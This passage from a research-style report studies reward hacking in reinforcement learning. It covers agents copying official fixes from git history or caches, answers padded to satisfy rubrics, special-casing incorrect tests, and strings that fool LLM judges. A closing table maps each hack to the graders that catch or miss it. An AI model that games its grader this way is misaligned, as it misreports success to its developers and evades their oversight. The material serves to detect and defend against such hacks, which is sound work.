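High acceptance rates alone can prove that two judges share errors. If two judges each accept 80% of the same hacks, they must both accept at least 60%, so ρ is at least 0.75. In the table above, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9% of the "answer explanation" texts and Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 61.6%. Both must therefore have accepted at least 39.5% of the texts, so ρ is between 0.51 and 0.79 if the smaller model is the training grader. With Qwen2.5-72B as the reference grader, ρ would have been zero for the same texts. All three judges belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so knowing that two judges share a family is a poor substitute for measuring the errors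 they share.

Judges can also make the same mistakes because some hacks are hard for any judge to recognise. Suppose that half of all hacks are obvious and half are subtle, and that each of two judges accepts 1% of the obvious ones and 39% of the subtle ones. Each judge then accepts 20% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both accept (0.01² + 0.39²)/2, or 7.6%, of all hacks. That makes ρ 0.38, nearly twice the 0.20 that complete independence would give. For two judges with the same error rates, the general formula is

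ρ = μ + σ²/μ,

where μ is the average chance that a judge accepts a hack and σ² is the variance of that chance from one hack to another. The more the hacks differ in difficulty, the more errors the judges share.

Software engineers had met the same problem decades earlier. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the experimenters ran each program on a million inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would have produced, and as many as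 eight failed on the same input. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Gupta and Joshi cite a finding about nine leading judges that supports the same conclusion. A judge from another model family can still be a useful reference grader, but a developer has to measure ρ on the hacks that matter instead of inferring it from the judge's family.

Another option is a judge trained to resist known tricks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* introduces two such judges, called Master-RMs. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did (0.90 for both). Both judges resist the master keys in the paper, but a model under training may find others.

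### Judges that share a rubric

In open-ended subjects such as medicine, the training grader is often a judge that uses a rubric, which lists weighted criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as satisfied. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, compares these rewards with the verdicts of three judges from different model families, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

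The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Before training, GPT-4o-mini credited criteria that most of the panel rejected in 10.3% of its medical judgments and 19.8% of its science judgments, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. Under GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The low error rates on the starting model's answers had understated the problem for both judges, because training concentrates on criteria where the judge can be fooled.

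The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. The training judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues see this as a sign of general limits in rubric grading, but both judges come from OpenAI, so the similarity is weak evidence about other model families. The count also excludes any error that even one panel member shared with the training judge, so the true rate of wrong credits is probably higher.

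The panel is imperfect too. Its members' agreement with human experts was 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 (macro-F1), about the same as human graders' agreement with one another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly has a stronger judge from another family grade answers every 20 training steps, and warns that this judge "is not ground truth". Wang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by planting the judge's biases themselves, which a developer with an ordinary judge cannot do.

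Changing the judge doesn't fix faults in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the three panel models compared answers from before and after RL. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model's for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

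The rubrics help explain the reversal. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for penalising errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore raise its score by writing long answers that mention everything. Any judge that applies the rubric faithfully will reward such answers, so even a stronger judge from another model family will make almost entirely the same error.

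It is less certain that the judges without a rubric were right. Their preference for the starting model may partly reflect a dislike of long answers. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the run trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end, while the run trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But HealthBench also uses rubrics and puts 76% of its weight on the presence of content, so it may have the same flaw. A medical expert reading a sample of the answers would be a better reference grader than either HealthBench or the judges without a rubric.

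Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that needs no second judge. They let the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. If the model is learning to write what the rubric describes, the difference should shrink. Across four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them, while the training reward kept rising. It can help decide when to stop training, but it cannot set a ceiling, because it does not identify which answers are correct.

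### Copied fixes and the limits of grading outcomes

Some hacks produce a correct result. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair and extend software in realistic project folders. On SWE-bench Verified, another selection of SWE-bench tasks, agents sometimes used "git show" to read the official fix from the project's stored history. On tasks that asked for a new feature, they recovered the missing code from build folders, packaged copies and caches. In one early run, agents copied code this way in 12.33% of all attempts at these feature tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

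Tests of the result cannot catch a copied fix, because the copied code is the project's own solution and passes the visible, hidden and isolated tests. ρ is 1 for all of them. Regrading the trained model's answers doesn't help either, because it would count every copied fix as an honest success.

A record of the agent's actions does reveal the copying, because the commands show where the solution came from. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large models trained with RL, gives several examples. An agent asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read the repaired code. Another downloaded a corrected file for the astronomy library Astropy from GitHub, and a third read the history of a bug report for the web framework Django to find the original fix.

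Xiaomi used such records before and during training. Before training, a separate "hack agent" searched the task environments for leaked solutions. It found many routes that the developers had not seen in training. The developers repeated the search and cleaning until the agent found no more. They also removed all project history after each task's starting point and restricted network access. During training, a language-model grader that could read the full record of each attempt set the reward to zero for confirmed copying. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final runs.

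That figure covers only the hacks that the audits detected. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a rate just below 2% would mean up to 500 confirmed hacks per step. Confirmed hacks earned no reward, but any copies that the audits missed earned the full reward.

Reading the record also has limits. An agent's statements about its intentions are weaker evidence than its actions, as the early exploits in EleutherAI's experiments showed. A model may also reproduce from memory an official fix that it read during pretraining. No command in the record would reveal this, and the model would look like an unusually quick programmer. Changing the task so that the published fix is no longer correct could expose it.

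### Why not train on the better grader?

A developer who has a better grader is often right to use it as the reward. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b greatly reduced the exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues measured, and Xiaomi's grader took the reward away from confirmed copies. A developer who knows that a test function can be replaced should fix that flaw before training, instead of leaving it open and measuring the damage.

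Cost is one reason to keep some graders out of training. Grading took 12.7% of the RL budget for Xiaomi's larger model, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million, though that grader also ranked the quality of successful solutions. Three frontier judges or a human expert could cost far more per answer. A reference grader has much less to read, because it needs to check only the answers that the training grader accepts. If a developer samples 512 answers to each of 2,000 hard problems and the training grader accepts 1.2% of the answers, the reference grader checks about 12,300. In a run of 460,800 answers, as in Yue and colleagues' experiment, an average acceptance rate of 50% would leave 230,400 to check.

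A grader also stops being an independent check when it supplies the reward, because training then reinforces outputs that exploit its errors. The developer needs another grader to find those errors.

A more accurate grader is not necessarily harder to exploit during RL. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a grader to produce the more accurate R1-Distill-Verifier, but the model in training exploited only the fine-tuned version. The original also had a flaw, since it accepted empty symbols as answers 23.6% of the time. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to find it.

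Even a grader that judges every outcome correctly may not prevent hacking. In an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, each coding task included one incorrect test, which the model could pass only by adding a special case for it. The experimenters collected answers under a prompt that encouraged special cases, and 28% contained them. They kept only answers without special cases, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them without the encouraging prompt. The model then hacked more often on new tasks of the same kind than it had before fine-tuning. When the experimenters kept the prompt during fine-tuning, hacking fell.

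The likely cause is the reasoning in the honest solutions. About a third of the examples stated an intention to pass the tests, and a fifth noted that a test was wrong, so the model probably learned to think about the tests even though every final answer was honest. The evidence is narrow, because it comes from supervised fine-tuning on 146 examples with a deliberate change of prompt, not from RL. GPT-4.1, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less after the same training. Still, a developer who rewards only correct outcomes has reason to keep measuring how often the model cheats.

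These considerations suggest using isolation in the training grader, because it works even if the model knows about it, as long as the barrier holds. Hidden tests, altered tasks and independent judges are more useful if at least some of them are never used for reward, since training could otherwise adapt the model to their particular errors. The table shows which graders can expose each of the main hacks.

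| Hack | Graders that usually catch it | Graders that usually miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to visible tests | Hidden tests with varied outputs | The visible tests, even in isolation |
| Replaced test function or early exit | Isolated tests; a record of the code and commands | Any number of tests in the same test program |
| Changed inputs, where the grader computes expected outputs afterwards | Tests with expected outputs computed in advance | Hidden tests in the same test program |
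| Memorised or guessed final answer | Altered tasks; checks of the reasoning | Rule-based matching; judges that compare final answers |
| "{" or an empty opening phrase | Rule-based matching; judges that resist such texts | Judges with the same weakness, whatever their family |
| Long answer that satisfies a rubric but is inaccurate | Human experts; possibly judges without the rubric | Stronger judges with the same rubric |
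| Fix copied from project history or a newer release | A record of the agent's commands | Hidden and isolated tests |
| Fix remembered from pretraining | Altered tasks | Hidden and isolated tests; a record of the agent's commands |
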